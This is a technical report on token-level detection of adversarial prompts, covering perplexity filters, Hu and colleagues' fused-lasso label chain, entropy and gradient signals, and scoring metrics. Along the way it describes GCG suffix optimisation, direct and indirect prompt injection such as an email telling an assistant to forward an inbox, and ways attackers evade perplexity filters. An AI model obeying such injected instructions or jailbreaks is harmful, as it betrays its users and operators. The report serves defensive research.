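# Detecting adversarial tokens in prompts with latent-variable models

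## Attacks on prompts and the task of labelling tokens

Adversarial token detection is a family of defences for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. An attacker can often make such a model break its rules by adding one stretch of text to a prompt and leaving most of the rest unchanged. A token-level detector tries to find that stretch by labelling each token of the prompt, roughly each word or word fragment, as ordinary or adversarial. One group of methods treats the labels as latent variables, meaning unobserved quantities in a probability model. These methods infer the labels from how unlikely each token is under a language model, and from the assumption that neighbouring tokens tend to share a label.

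### Tokens, surprisal and perplexity

A tokeniser cuts text into tokens before it reaches a language model. A common word usually becomes one token, and a rare word several. Byte-pair encoders, a widespread kind of tokeniser, give a string its own token only if it appears often enough in their training data, as *Broken-Token* (2025) explains. Enciphered text therefore breaks into more and shorter tokens than the same text in plain form.

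At each position in a text, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, given the preceding tokens. To examine a prompt, a detector runs the model over it and looks up the probability $p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$ of the token $x_i$ at each position $i$. The token's surprisal is the negative logarithm of this probability, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. A token with probability 1 has a surprisal of 0, and a token with probability 0.001 has a surprisal of 6.9 nats.

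Perplexity turns the surprisals of a whole stretch of $n$ tokens into one number, the exponential of their average:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

If a model gives four successive tokens the probabilities 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.01, their surprisals are 0.69, 1.61, 2.30 and 4.61 nats. The average is 2.30 and the perplexity is 10, so the model is on average as uncertain as if it had to pick among ten equally likely tokens. A fifth token with a probability of one in a million has a surprisal of 13.8 nats, which doubles the average to 4.61 and raises the perplexity to 100.

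Real text behaves the same way. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives the example of "This film is good", which has a perplexity of about 137 under GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Changing "good" to "bad" raises the perplexity to 237, while misspelling it as "goodd" raises it to 1,045. Perplexity measures how unusual the wording is, so a harmless typo can raise it far more than a reversal of meaning. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) lists another drawback, which is that perplexity values from different language models are not comparable. A threshold that suits GPT-2 therefore has to be reset for any other model.

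### Jailbreaks, injections and suffixes

A jailbreak is a prompt meant to make a model do what its safety training forbids, such as giving instructions for a crime. In prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in text that the model processes, so that it follows them instead of those from its user or operator (the company that deploys it). In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instructions into the conversation, for instance to override the operator's standing instructions. In indirect prompt injection, they reach the model through a document, web page or tool result. For example, an email assistant asked to summarise an inbox may read a message containing an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger.

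The US standards institute NIST (2025) traces many of these weaknesses to the fact that models receive instructions and data through the same channel. It compares this flaw to the one behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which someone types database commands into a field meant for data.

Sources use the terms "jailbreaking" and "prompt injection" differently. NIST treats jailbreaking as one kind of "direct prompting attack". Willison's weblog note *Adversarial Machine Learning* objected that an earlier edition of NIST's taxonomy wrongly made jailbreaking a subset of prompt injection. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* (2025) lists the adversarial suffix, usually a jailbreaking device, among its injection scenarios. The distinction matters in practice for a detector because the text around the attack differs. A jailbreaking suffix normally appears next to a harmful request from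 the same person. Injected instructions mostly appear inside an innocent document by somebody else, which the user still wants the model to read.

An adversarial suffix is a string appended to a request and optimised to make the model comply. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known method for producing one, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). GCG starts with a meaningless placeholder after the request and changes it to try to raise the probability that the model begins its reply by agreeing to help. At each step, it uses the model's gradients (the rates at which the objective changes with the input) to shortlist single-token replacements, tests a sample of them, and keeps the best. In the paper's experiments, a suffix had 20 tokens and the search ran for 500 steps. One suffix optimised on 25 harmful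 requests against Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023, also worked on 98 of 100 requests not used in the search.

The suffixes look like gibberish because that objective doesn't reward readability. The search accepts a bracket, half a word, a programming term or a scrap of another language if the swap makes agreement more likely, even if the new token doesn't form a phrase with its neighbours. A language model that predicts ordinary text therefore assigns very low probability to most of the suffix.

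### Filters that average surprisal

The earliest defences against GCG used this directly. A global perplexity filter computes one perplexity for the whole prompt and rejects the prompt if the value exceeds a threshold. Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, ran GPT-2 over 1,407 GCG prompts and about 175,000 ordinary ones. Nearly 90% of the GCG prompts had a perplexity above 1,000, and all of those with a real optimised suffix were above 200. (Some still carried the row of exclamation marks from which the search begins. Repetition is easy to predict, and these scored below 18.)

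Ordinary prompts made it hard to set a perplexity threshold because some had perplexities ten times higher than the attacks, particularly single words and short phrases, and those involving code, mathematics, misspellings or languages other than English. The best single threshold, close to 1,000, reached an F2 score of 87.2%, a measure that weights missed attacks more heavily than false alarms. A small classifier that used the prompt's length as well as its perplexity reached 94.2%. Neither method helps detect jailbreaks that people write by hand. The classifier missed all 23 of those in the test set because their perplexity resembles that of other English text.

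Prompt length matters so much because the filter averages surprisal over all the tokens. In a made-up example, ordinary tokens have an average surprisal of 3 nats, each token of a ten-token suffix has 9, and the filter raises an alarm when the mean exceeds 5 nats (a perplexity of about 148). After a request of 14 tokens, the suffix brings the mean to 5.5 nats and the perplexity to 245, so the filter catches it. After a pasted article and question totalling 186 tokens, the same suffix brings the mean only to 3.3 nats. The perplexity rises from 20 to 27, which is too small a change to detect with any usable threshold.

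The obvious fix is a windowed perplexity filter, which cuts the prompt into short chunks, computes the perplexity of each and rejects the prompt if any chunk exceeds the threshold. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested this filter, with windows of ten tokens, and the global filter on five open chat models. They set each threshold at the highest perplexity found in a standard collection of harmful requests without suffixes, so that none of those requests could trigger it. The windowed filter caught every GCG prompt, and the global filter caught nearly all of them.

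On average, the global filter flagged 6.3% of ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval, a test set for chat models, and the windowed filter flagged 8.9%. Jain and colleagues judged that dropping one benign query in ten would be untenable. They also tested an attacker who adapts to the filters by adding a penalty for high perplexity to the GCG objective. At a moderate penalty, suffixes of 20 tokens passed the ten-token window 17% of the time, and suffixes of 10 tokens passed it 32% of the time. How well a window works depends on whether its length suits the attack, and the defender doesn't know the attack's length in advance.

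Even when a window detects an attack, it gives little information about where the attack begins. In the 196-token prompt above, the suffix occupies tokens 187 to 196. Ten-token windows split it between one covering tokens 181 to 190, of which only four belong to the suffix, and a final one covering the remaining six. Their mean surprisals are 5.4 and 9 nats, respectively. With a threshold of 5 nats, both windows are flagged, including six tokens of the user's own text. With a threshold of 6 nats, only the last window is flagged, and the first four tokens of the suffix are missed. Single-token windows can mark the boundary precisely, but then every rare name or typo in the prompt looks like an attack.

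Every filter of this kind also has trouble with readable attacks. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a test of perplexity thresholds on attacks hidden in emails that the model retrieves. The thresholds worked extremely well against an attack that produces unreadable strings but poorly against one that produces readable text. Some later attack programs optimise their suffixes for fluency to evade such filters.

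### One hidden label per token

Labelling tokens means deciding which tokens in a prompt come from an attack, rather than whether the whole prompt is too strange. In *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2023) give each token $x_i$ in the observed sequence $x_1,\dots,x_n$ a hidden label $c_i$, which is 0 if the token comes from ordinary language and 1 if it comes from an attack. The defender infers $c_1,\dots,c_n$ from the tokens, either as definite zeros and ones or as a probability for each position. Hu and colleagues link each label to the next in a chain, so evidence from one token also affects the labels inferred for its neighbours.

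An adversarial token is one that belongs to the part of a prompt an attacker added to change the model's behaviour, whether or not its content is harmful. In a GCG prompt, only the suffix tokens are labelled 1, and the request's tokens count as ordinary even when the request is harmful. Hu and colleagues' detector therefore assigns a probability of 0.99997 that a plain request for help with stealing from a charity contains no adversarial tokens. The model still relies on its safety training to refuse that request. The definition is harder to apply when an attacker writes the whole prompt as one persuasive story, because there may be no boundary between adversarial and ordinary tokens.

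A detector can deliver up to three kinds of answer. The verdict is whether the prompt contains an attack, that is, whether at least one $c_i$ equals 1. Whole-prompt classifiers such as Llama Guard, a language model that Meta trained to classify prompts, give only the verdict. The location is the full set of adversarial tokens. A system could use it to delete an injected instruction from a web page and still summarise the rest, or to show a human reviewer which words caused the alarm. The onset is the position of the first adversarial token. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, 2026) estimates it while the model is still processing the prompt. If an adversarial suffix runs to the end of the prompt, the onset also determines the location. Locating an instruction in the middle of a document requires finding its end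 as well.

### Scoring a detector

Researchers can score the labels because they build the test prompts themselves and know which tokens they appended. Take a prompt of ten tokens whose last four are adversarial, and a detector that marks tokens 5 to 9:

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True label | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
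| Inferred label | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The verdict is right and the onset comes two tokens early. For the location, Hu and colleagues use four measures:

- Token precision is the share of marked tokens that are truly adversarial, here 3 of 5, or 0.60.
- Token recall is the share of adversarial tokens that the detector marked, here 3 of 4, or 0.75.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, $2 \times 0.60 \times 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75)$, or 0.67.
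- Intersection over union (IoU) divides the tokens that are both marked and adversarial by the tokens that are either. Three tokens are both and six are either, which gives 0.50.

For a given set of counts, IoU = F1 / (2 − F1). IoU therefore never exceeds F1, and either score can be calculated from the other, so reporting both in a table adds no information.

Precision, recall and F1 can also be computed for verdicts by counting prompts instead of tokens, and the two uses are easy to confuse. A detector can have a perfect F1 for verdicts and a mediocre one for tokens, as the detector in the example would if it got the same results on every test prompt.

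The false-positive rate, the share of benign prompts that the detector flags, matters at least as much for verdicts. Because most traffic is benign, even a low rate can produce many false alarms. If one prompt in a thousand is an attack, the 8.9% rate of Jain and colleagues' windowed filter means about 89 false alarms for every attack. Precision measured on a test set with equal numbers of attacks and benign prompts does not show this effect.

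Unlike all these figures, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) doesn't depend on where the defender puts the threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign prompt (ties count half), so 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means guessing. Alshaalan and Rodrigues picked benign prompts whose perplexities matched those of fluent attacks, then scored both sets by global perplexity. With LLaMA-2-7B as the model, the AUROC was 0.46.

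## What a single token reveals about its label

An average over a whole prompt can hide a short unusual stretch, so a token-level detector first evaluates each token separately. Hu and colleagues compare two possible sources for each token. A language model should predict a token fairly well if an ordinary writer produced it, whereas a token from an attacker's search program could be almost anything. The evidence about the label is how much more probable the token is under one source than under the other.

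### Two distributions and a cut-off

For ordinary text, the detector uses the language model's probability of the token given everything before it. For adversarial text, it uses a uniform distribution over a set $\Sigma$ of possible tokens:

$$p_{0,i} = p_{\mathrm{LLM}}(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}), \qquad p_{1,i} = \frac{1}{|\Sigma|}$$

The 2023 paper describes $\Sigma$ as the tokens built from ASCII characters (unaccented Latin letters, digits and common punctuation). A 2025 workshop poster by Hu and colleagues describes it as the set of printable tokens.

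The log-likelihood ratio is the logarithm of how much more probable the token is under the adversarial account than under the ordinary one. Writing $s_i = -\log p_{0,i}$ for the token's surprisal gives

$$\ell_i = \log\frac{p_{1,i}}{p_{0,i}} = s_i - \log|\Sigma|$$

The ratio is the token's surprisal minus $\log|\Sigma|$, which is the same at every position. A token therefore counts towards the adversarial label when its surprisal is above $\log|\Sigma|$, and towards the ordinary label when it is below. Suppose $\Sigma$ has 50,000 tokens, close to the size of GPT-2's full vocabulary. The cut-off is then $\log 50{,}000$, or about 10.8 nats, so a token counts towards the adversarial label only if the language model gave it a probability below one in 50,000. The exact size of the set matters little, because halving it lowers the cut-off by only 0.7 nats.

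Bayes' rule turns the ratio into a probability. If both labels are equally likely beforehand and the detector ignores neighbouring tokens, the probability that a token is adversarial is $1/(1+e^{-\ell_i})$. A token with a surprisal of 3 nats has a ratio of −7.8 and a probability of 0.0004. At 12 nats, the ratio is +1.2 and the probability is 0.77. The ratio has no upper limit, but it cannot fall below −10.8, its value for a perfectly predicted token, so a single token can provide only limited evidence for the ordinary label.

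A cut-off of 10.8 nats is high, even for gibberish. *Machine Against the RAG* (2024) studies documents that an attacker optimises and plants in a database to stop a question-answering system from answering. Under Llama-2-7B, an open model from 2023, these documents had an average perplexity of 291 (about 5.7 nats per token), compared with 16 (about 2.8 nats) for clean documents. In a document with a perplexity of 291, the ratios add up to a negative number, so labelling all of it ordinary fits better than labelling all of it adversarial. A detector would have to find a stretch of tokens that are much less predictable than the document's average.

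GCG suffixes can contain such stretches. For one request with a GCG suffix, Hu and colleagues report a probability of about $10^{-27}$ that the prompt contains no adversarial tokens. That is 62 nats of evidence after allowing for the prior on the labels. The evidence gets this large because the log ratios of successive tokens add up, even if each token exceeds the cut-off by only a few nats.

### Names, typos, code and plain instructions

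Many tokens in honest prompts are also hard to predict, and many in attacks are easy to predict. The table applies the 10.8-nat cut-off to some typical cases, using illustrative surprisals.

| Token | Surprisal | Ratio | Counts towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| First piece of a rare surname | 12.0 | +1.2 | adversarial |
| The same piece when the surname recurs | 1.5 | −9.3 | ordinary |
| Stray letter in a misspelt word | 13.0 | +2.2 | adversarial |
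| Closing bracket in code | 0.5 | −10.3 | ordinary |
| Three characters of a random access key | 12.5 | +1.7 | adversarial |
| Word in a language the model knows poorly | 9.0 | −1.8 | ordinary, narrowly |
| First word of an injected instruction | 7.0 | −3.8 | ordinary |
| Later word of the same instruction | 2.0 | −8.8 | ordinary |

A rare name raises the ratio, mostly at its first appearance, when little in the preceding text helps the model predict the name's first token. Later tokens in the name are often easier to predict, and when the name recurs, the model can copy it from the earlier text.

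A typo can push the ratio up further. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* gives perplexities for "This film is good" and "This film is goodd", which allow a rough estimate. If the tokeniser splits "goodd" into "good" and "d", the two sentences differ only by the final "d", so the difference in their total surprisal is the surprisal of that token. It is between 13 and 15 nats, depending on whether the perplexities include the first word, so a single typo is enough to cross the cut-off.

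Code can push the ratio in either direction. Brackets, indentation and repeated variable names are easy to predict, while new identifiers, web addresses and numbers are not. Random strings are the hardest case because the uniform distribution describes them fairly well. If each character of an access key is equally likely to be any of 64, a three-character token has a surprisal of about 12.5 nats even under a perfect language model, so a better scoring model can't remove this kind of error.

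With an unfamiliar language, the error does come from the scoring model, which assigns low probabilities to normal words. Their ratios then rise towards the cut-off and sometimes past it. This is a concern for Hu and colleagues' detector because it uses the smallest version of GPT-2, which was trained mainly on English. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026), a study of detecting machine-written text, found that GPT-2 did worse on multilingual texts than GPT-Neo, which was trained on more varied data. The study attributes this to GPT-2's weaker and less stable probabilities outside English.

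An injected instruction in plain English lowers the ratio. Its first word may be somewhat surprising if the surrounding document is about something else, but the rest reads like any other English sentence. If 20 such tokens have an average surprisal of 3 nats, their ratios sum to −156. That is overwhelming evidence for the wrong label, and a longer instruction adds more. Lowering the cut-off wouldn't help much, because the ordinary tokens around the instruction have similar surprisals.

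### The first token

The language model has no preceding text at position 1, so even a common opening word can have a high surprisal. Hu and colleagues noticed that their detector often flagged this token. They correct this by setting $p_{0,1} = p_{1,1}$, which makes the log ratio zero. The first token then provides no evidence about its label, which depends instead on the prior and on the penalty for differing from the second token's label.

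The correction does little harm, since all but the shortest attacks have other tokens to detect. But it covers only the first token, and the second and third also have very little context. A fuller remedy is to put other text before the user's message. Alshaalan and Rodrigues use the deployed model's system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) when they compute their signal, so even the first user token has context.

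### A uniform distribution for attacks

GCG doesn't draw tokens at random, and its suffixes contain recognisable fragments. The suffix in Hu and colleagues' example includes "Now write" and "please?" among stray brackets and broken words. "Write" is fairly predictable after "Now", so it probably counts towards the ordinary label even though it is part of the attack. The same happens with any exclamation marks left over from the start of the search.

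The uniform distribution also sets a higher cut-off than a more realistic distribution would. If attackers drew evenly from only 5,000 tokens, the correct cut-off for those tokens would be 8.5 nats instead of 10.8. Hu and colleagues' label bias $\mu$, a constant penalty for each token labelled adversarial, changes the cut-off to $\log|\Sigma| + \mu$. They tuned the bias for eight scoring models, and five of the values were negative and one was positive. Negative values lower the cut-off, which is what we would expect if the uniform distribution gave real suffix tokens too little probability. This is weak evidence, though, because they tuned the bias together with the penalty on label changes.

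In return, the defender needs no examples of attacks. Whichever token in $\Sigma$ the attacker picks, $p_{1,i}$ is at least $1/|\Sigma|$, so an attacker can't evade detection merely by using different tokens from those in older attacks. A distribution fitted to known suffixes would separate them more sharply from ordinary text but could assign a very low probability to tokens found only in new attacks.

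Tokens outside $\Sigma$ cause a smaller problem. Strictly, a uniform distribution over ASCII tokens gives a Chinese character a probability of zero, so the detector would always label it ordinary, and attackers could use such characters to evade detection. Hu and colleagues' formula avoids this by giving every token a probability of $1/|\Sigma|$, including those outside the set. The detector can then flag any token, although the probabilities add up to more than 1.

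### Gibberish in the context

The most serious difficulty is that $p_{0,i}$ depends on all the preceding tokens, including the adversarial ones. At the first token of an adversarial suffix, the language model's context contains only ordinary text, so the surprisal measures how unlikely the token is in ordinary text, which is the quantity the detector should use. Ten tokens later, the context also contains ten tokens of gibberish, and $p_{0,i}$ measures how likely the token is to follow that gibberish.

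This contamination can weaken the evidence inside the suffix. A language model's predictions depend on the preceding text, and after a run of junk they tend to spread probability over more tokens. In the extreme case, the model would spread it evenly over 50,000 tokens. Every further token would then have a surprisal of 10.8 nats and a ratio of zero, because both accounts would give it the same probability. Alshaalan and Rodrigues observe a milder effect, in which optimised suffixes often cause a lasting rise in the model's uncertainty about the next token. Their detector uses this rise as its signal.

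Contamination can also create false evidence after an attack ends. If gibberish sits in the middle of a document, the first ordinary words after it have higher surprisal because the gibberish doesn't help the model predict them. The detector may then label those words adversarial too.

A stricter detector would predict each ordinary token from only the earlier ordinary tokens. But the labels are unknown, and a prompt of $n$ tokens has $2^n$ possible labellings, so the detector would need a separate set of predictions for each possible selection of earlier tokens. Hu and colleagues' simplification needs one forward pass (a single run of the model over the prompt), after which each token's two probabilities are fixed.

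### Uncertainty before the token

Surprisal takes little compute to obtain. The defender can calculate it with any language model that gives the probability of each prompt token, even if that isn't the model being protected. The version of GPT-2 that Hu and colleagues used has 124 million parameters, takes up less than 1 GB of memory and runs on an ordinary processor.

Alshaalan and Rodrigues use next-token entropy instead, which measures how uncertain the model is before it reads the token:

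$$H_i = -\sum_{v} p(v \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}) \log p(v \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. Entropy equals the average surprisal that position $i$ would have if the model drew the token from its own predictions, so the two signals agree on average for text that the model predicts well. They can differ greatly at a single position. Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 0.99 and spreads the remaining 0.01 evenly over 10,000 others. The entropy is only 0.15 nats, but if one of the unlikely tokens appears, its surprisal is 13.8 nats. The token can't affect the entropy until the next position, when it is part of the context. Entropy is therefore better suited to detecting a change in context than to judging a single token. Alshaalan and Rodrigues justify using it on the grounds that where many continuations are plausible, an attacker has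 more tokens to optimise over without making the text less fluent.

They also compared surprisal and entropy with each token scored separately, using LLaMA-2-7B and their perplexity-matched test set of 1,012 attacks and 1,012 ordinary prompts. Each prompt's score was its highest single-token value. Surprisal reached an AUROC of 0.78 and an F1 of 0.73 for classifying prompts, while entropy reached 0.71 and 0.70. Flagging every prompt in a balanced set gives an F1 of 0.67, so neither signal is strong when tokens are scored one at a time. The AUROC for surprisal ranged from 0.76 to 0.91 across the six models they tested.

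Computing entropy requires the model's full distribution at each position, whereas surprisal requires only the probability of the token that appeared. A company running its own model gets the distribution from the forward pass it performs anyway. An outside developer whose interface returns only generated text can't compute entropy for that model. Rubenbauer, Steindl and colleagues apply an entropy measure to the model's output in *Detection of Adversarial Prompts with Model Predictive Entropy*. This can help classify the prompt as a whole, but it doesn't label individual tokens.

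### Influence on the reply

*Token Highlighter* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2025) directly measures whether a token affects what the model does, which surprisal and entropy do not. It defines the affirmation loss as the negative logarithm of the probability that the protected model will reply "Sure, I'd like to help you with this." It then calculates the gradient of this loss with respect to each token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token inside the model. A token's influence is the length of its gradient, which measures how strongly a small change in the embedding would alter the probability of that reply. The defence thus locates adversarial tokens using gradients similar to those the GCG attack uses to choose them.

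Token Highlighter marks the 25% of tokens with the greatest influence and shrinks their embeddings before the model replies. On Vicuna-7B, this reduced the average success rate of six kinds of jailbreak from 73% to 14%, and shrinking the embeddings of randomly chosen tokens worked less well. A GCG attack designed with full knowledge of the defence raised the success rate by about 10 percentage points. In examples of jailbreaks written in readable text rather than gibberish, the marked tokens included role-play set-ups and demands that the reply begin with an affirmation.

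These results show that the gradient helps to disarm attacks, but not that it labels tokens correctly. The method always marks a quarter of the prompt, whether or not it contains an attack. In harmless questions, Hu, Chen and Ho found that it marked punctuation and words such as "How" and "Please". The fixed share also limits its accuracy as a labeller. With a 20-token request and a 20-token suffix, it marks ten tokens, so it can find at most half of the suffix. In a 200-token document with a ten-token injection, it marks 50 tokens, so its token precision can't exceed 0.20. A variable threshold would remove these limits, but the defender would first have to learn which gradient lengths are typical of ordinary prompts.

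The gradient also requires the most access. The defender needs the protected model's weights and must run an extra forward pass and a backward pass, which computes the gradient, before the model can reply. Signals based on attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens, also require access to the model's internals but not a backward pass.

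## Why neighbouring tokens share a label

A typo can be as surprising as a token in a GCG suffix, but it usually sits among predictable words. A suffix token has other suffix tokens beside it, because GCG adds its tokens as one block. Hu and colleagues use this difference by penalizing every change of label between adjacent tokens.

### The cost of a labelling

Their detector picks the labels that minimise

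$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\left[(1-c_i)\log p_{0,i} + c_i\log p_{1,i}\right] + \lambda\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}|c_{i+1}-c_i| + \mu\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i$$

The first sum measures how badly the labels fit the tokens. A token labelled ordinary adds its surprisal under the language model, and a token labelled adversarial adds $\log|\Sigma|$, its surprisal under the uniform distribution. In the second sum, $|c_{i+1}-c_i|$ is 1 where the label changes and 0 elsewhere, so each change adds the coupling strength $\lambda$. The third sum adds the label bias $\mu$ for every token labelled adversarial.

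Comparing any labelling with the all-ordinary one makes the trade-off clearer. Marking some tokens as adversarial lowers the total cost only if

$$\sum_{i:\,c_i=1}(\ell_i-\mu) > \lambda\times(\text{number of label changes})$$

where $\ell_i$ is the token's log-likelihood ratio. The difference $\ell_i-\mu$ is the token's net evidence. Hu and colleagues' default values are $\lambda=20$ and $\mu=-1$, so a token's net evidence is its ratio plus 1.

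A typo in the middle of a normal sentence might have a surprisal of 13 nats. With the cut-off at 10.8 nats, its ratio is 2.2 and its net evidence is 3.2. Marking it as adversarial would require two label changes, which carry a penalty of 40, so it stays ordinary. The same penalty keeps a predictable word deep inside a long suffix adversarial. If its net evidence is −6, labelling it ordinary would gain 6 nats but add two label changes.

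Moving the edge of a marked span by one token doesn't change the number of label changes, so $\lambda$ affects whether the detector marks a span at all, while the tokens and $\mu$ determine where the edges fall. An unusual word directly before a suffix will therefore often end up inside the span.

At $\lambda=0$ the links between neighbouring labels disappear, and the detector marks every token whose surprisal exceeds $\log|\Sigma|+\mu$, or 9.8 nats with the default bias. When $\lambda$ is very large, the penalty for changing labels outweighs any evidence for a change, so all tokens get the same label. The detector then marks the whole prompt if its average surprisal exceeds 9.8 nats, excluding the first token, which provides no evidence. This is a global perplexity filter with a threshold of about 18,000. Matching Alon and Kamfonas's best threshold, close to 1,000, would require a bias of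 about −3.9.

The penalty on changes comes from the fused lasso, a regression method that Tibshirani, Saunders and colleagues designed for features with a meaningful order (*Sparsity and smoothness via the fused lasso*, 2005). The ordinary lasso penalises the absolute values of the coefficients, which pushes many of them to zero. The fused lasso also penalises the differences between successive coefficients, which makes many neighbouring coefficients equal. Hu and colleagues apply this penalty on differences to labels instead of coefficients. Their bias term matches the ordinary lasso penalty when $\mu$ is positive, but the default $\mu$ is negative, which encourages adversarial labels.

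### The same terms as a prior

Hu and colleagues also present the two penalties as a prior, a probability distribution over labellings before the detector looks at the tokens:

$$p(c_1,\dots,c_n) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\left(-\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}|c_{i+1}-c_i| - \mu\sum_{i=1}^{n}c_i\right)$$

The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities of all $2^n$ labellings add up to 1. Multiplying the prior by the probability of the tokens given their labels gives the posterior, up to another constant. The negative logarithm of the posterior is the objective above plus a constant, so the labelling that minimises the objective is the most probable one.

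Read literally, the default prior makes little sense. If $\mu=0$, each label differs from the previous one with probability $1/(1+e^{\lambda})$. At $\lambda=20$ this is one in 485 million, so a prompt of 200 tokens has a chance of about one in 2.4 million of containing any change. Nearly all the remaining probability is split evenly between a prompt with no adversarial tokens and a prompt made up entirely of them.

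Setting $\mu=-1$ makes an all-adversarial prompt of $n$ tokens $e^n$ times as probable a priori as an all-ordinary one, a factor of 485 million for a prompt of only 20 tokens. The detector still works on normal text because the tokens provide much stronger evidence than the bias does. An ordinary token with a surprisal of 3 nats contributes 7.8 nats towards the ordinary label, while the bias contributes 1 nat towards the adversarial label.

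It is more useful to think of $\lambda$ as a threshold, the evidence that the detector requires for each boundary. To compare the defaults with a prior based on plausible rates, suppose that an attack begins once in 100,000 tokens of traffic and lasts 20 tokens on average. For a span in the middle of a text, these rates correspond to $\lambda\approx7.2$ and $\mu\approx0.05$. A 5-token span then needs about 15 nats of evidence, compared with 35 under the defaults. A 20-token span needs 15.5 nats, compared with 20, and a 40-token span needs 16.5, compared with zero. The defaults therefore require more evidence than this prior for short spans and less for long ones.

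One reason to be stricter than the rates suggest is that the scoring model may predict a language poorly. It then overestimates the surprisal of one word after another, and the detector adds up these errors as if they were separate pieces of evidence. Sutton and McCallum (2010), in *An Introduction to Conditional Random Fields*, describe a similar problem with classifiers that assume independent features. Duplicating every feature makes such a classifier more confident without adding any information, and they warn that overconfident estimates are especially troublesome when a sequence model has to combine them. A high $\lambda$ partly compensates for this, though Hu and colleagues don't justify their value that way.

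### Hidden Markov models, random fields and this chain

Three standard kinds of model link neighbouring labels, and Hu and colleagues' detector has something in common with each.

A hidden Markov model describes how labels and observations arise together. Sutton and McCallum define it by two assumptions, which are that each label depends only on the previous label and each observation only on its own label. In this report's notation,

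$$p(c,x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(c_i \mid c_{i-1})\,p(x_i \mid c_i)$$

with $p(c_1\mid c_0)$ standing for the distribution of the first label.

A Markov random field is a product of factors that each score a small group of variables. The factors need not be probabilities, so a constant such as $Z$ normalises their product. The links between variables have no direction, and a variable is independent of all the others once its neighbours are known. Hu and colleagues' prior is a Markov random field in which each label's neighbours are the labels immediately before and after it.

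A conditional random field models the probability of the labels given the observations, $p(c\mid x)$, and normalises it separately for each input. It does not model the text itself, so its factors can use any feature of the text, such as capitalisation or the next word. Developers usually fit its weights to labelled examples.

The detector does not satisfy the hidden Markov model's second assumption, because even when we know that a token is ordinary, its probability $p_{0,i}$ still depends on all the tokens before it. Hu and colleagues' diagram omits these links and connects each token only to its label. *Explicit-Duration Markov Switching Models* (Chiappa, 2014) covers chains of this type. The best known is the autoregressive hidden Markov model, in which each observation depends on its hidden state and on a fixed number of earlier observations. The language model extends that dependence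 to all the preceding text.

The extra links don't make inference harder, because the detector observes all the tokens. Inference would be much harder if a token also depended directly on several earlier labels. *Discovering group dynamics in coordinated time series via hierarchical recurrent switching-state models* (2024) makes the same distinction for a related model, in which an observation may depend on many earlier observations but on only one hidden state, so the standard step-by-step algorithms still apply.

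Given the tokens, the posterior over labels is a linear-chain conditional random field. Sutton and McCallum show that this holds for every hidden Markov model, and it also holds here because the token probabilities are fixed once the language model has processed the prompt. The only adjustable parameters are $\lambda$ and $\mu$, which Hu and colleagues set by hand or by grid search.

### How long a span has to be

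The inequality above gives the shortest span that the detector will mark. Suppose that each token of an attack exceeds the 10.8-nat cut-off by 2 nats. The bias adds 1, so the net evidence is 3 nats per token. At the end of a prompt, the labels change only once, from ordinary to adversarial, and the span's net evidence must total more than 20 nats. This takes seven tokens, which provide 21. In the middle of a prompt, the labels must also change back, so the total must exceed 40 nats, which takes 14 tokens.

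The next table repeats the calculation for other strengths of evidence, with ordinary text around each span. Spans at the start can need one more token than spans at the end because the first token's ratio is zero.

| Excess over the cut-off, per token | Net evidence, per token | Tokens needed at the end | At the start | In the middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 nats | 1.5 nats | 14 | 14 | 27 |
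| 2 nats | 3 nats | 7 | 8 | 14 |
| 5 nats | 6 nats | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| 8 nats | 9 nats | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Harmless text can also pass these thresholds if its hard-to-predict tokens are consecutive. A random access key of 60 characters, split into 20 tokens of about 12.5 nats each, provides 53 nats of net evidence. The detector would flag it even in the middle of a prompt, and at the end of a prompt eight such tokens are enough.

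### Attacks inside documents

The penalty for changing labels applies twice when adversarial tokens are in the middle of a text. This matters most for indirect prompt injection, where the attacker's words often have somebody else's text on both sides. A detector that reliably finds ten-token suffixes may miss the same ten tokens inside an email, because at 3 nats each they provide 30 nats of net evidence, which is enough to outweigh the penalty for one label change but not for two.

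Against some models, attacks succeed less often when the adversarial tokens are placed away from the end of the text. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) reports GCG attacks with ten adversarial tokens on a film-review classifier built from Pythia-1.4B, a small open model. The attack succeeded 97% of the time with the tokens at the end, 58% with them nine-tenths of the way through, and 26% with them at the start. The paper attributes this pattern to the classifier reading its prediction from the last position. Chat models may behave differently, as *Beyond Suffixes* (2026) found that neither the start nor the end was consistently the better place for optimised tokens across the chat models it tested.

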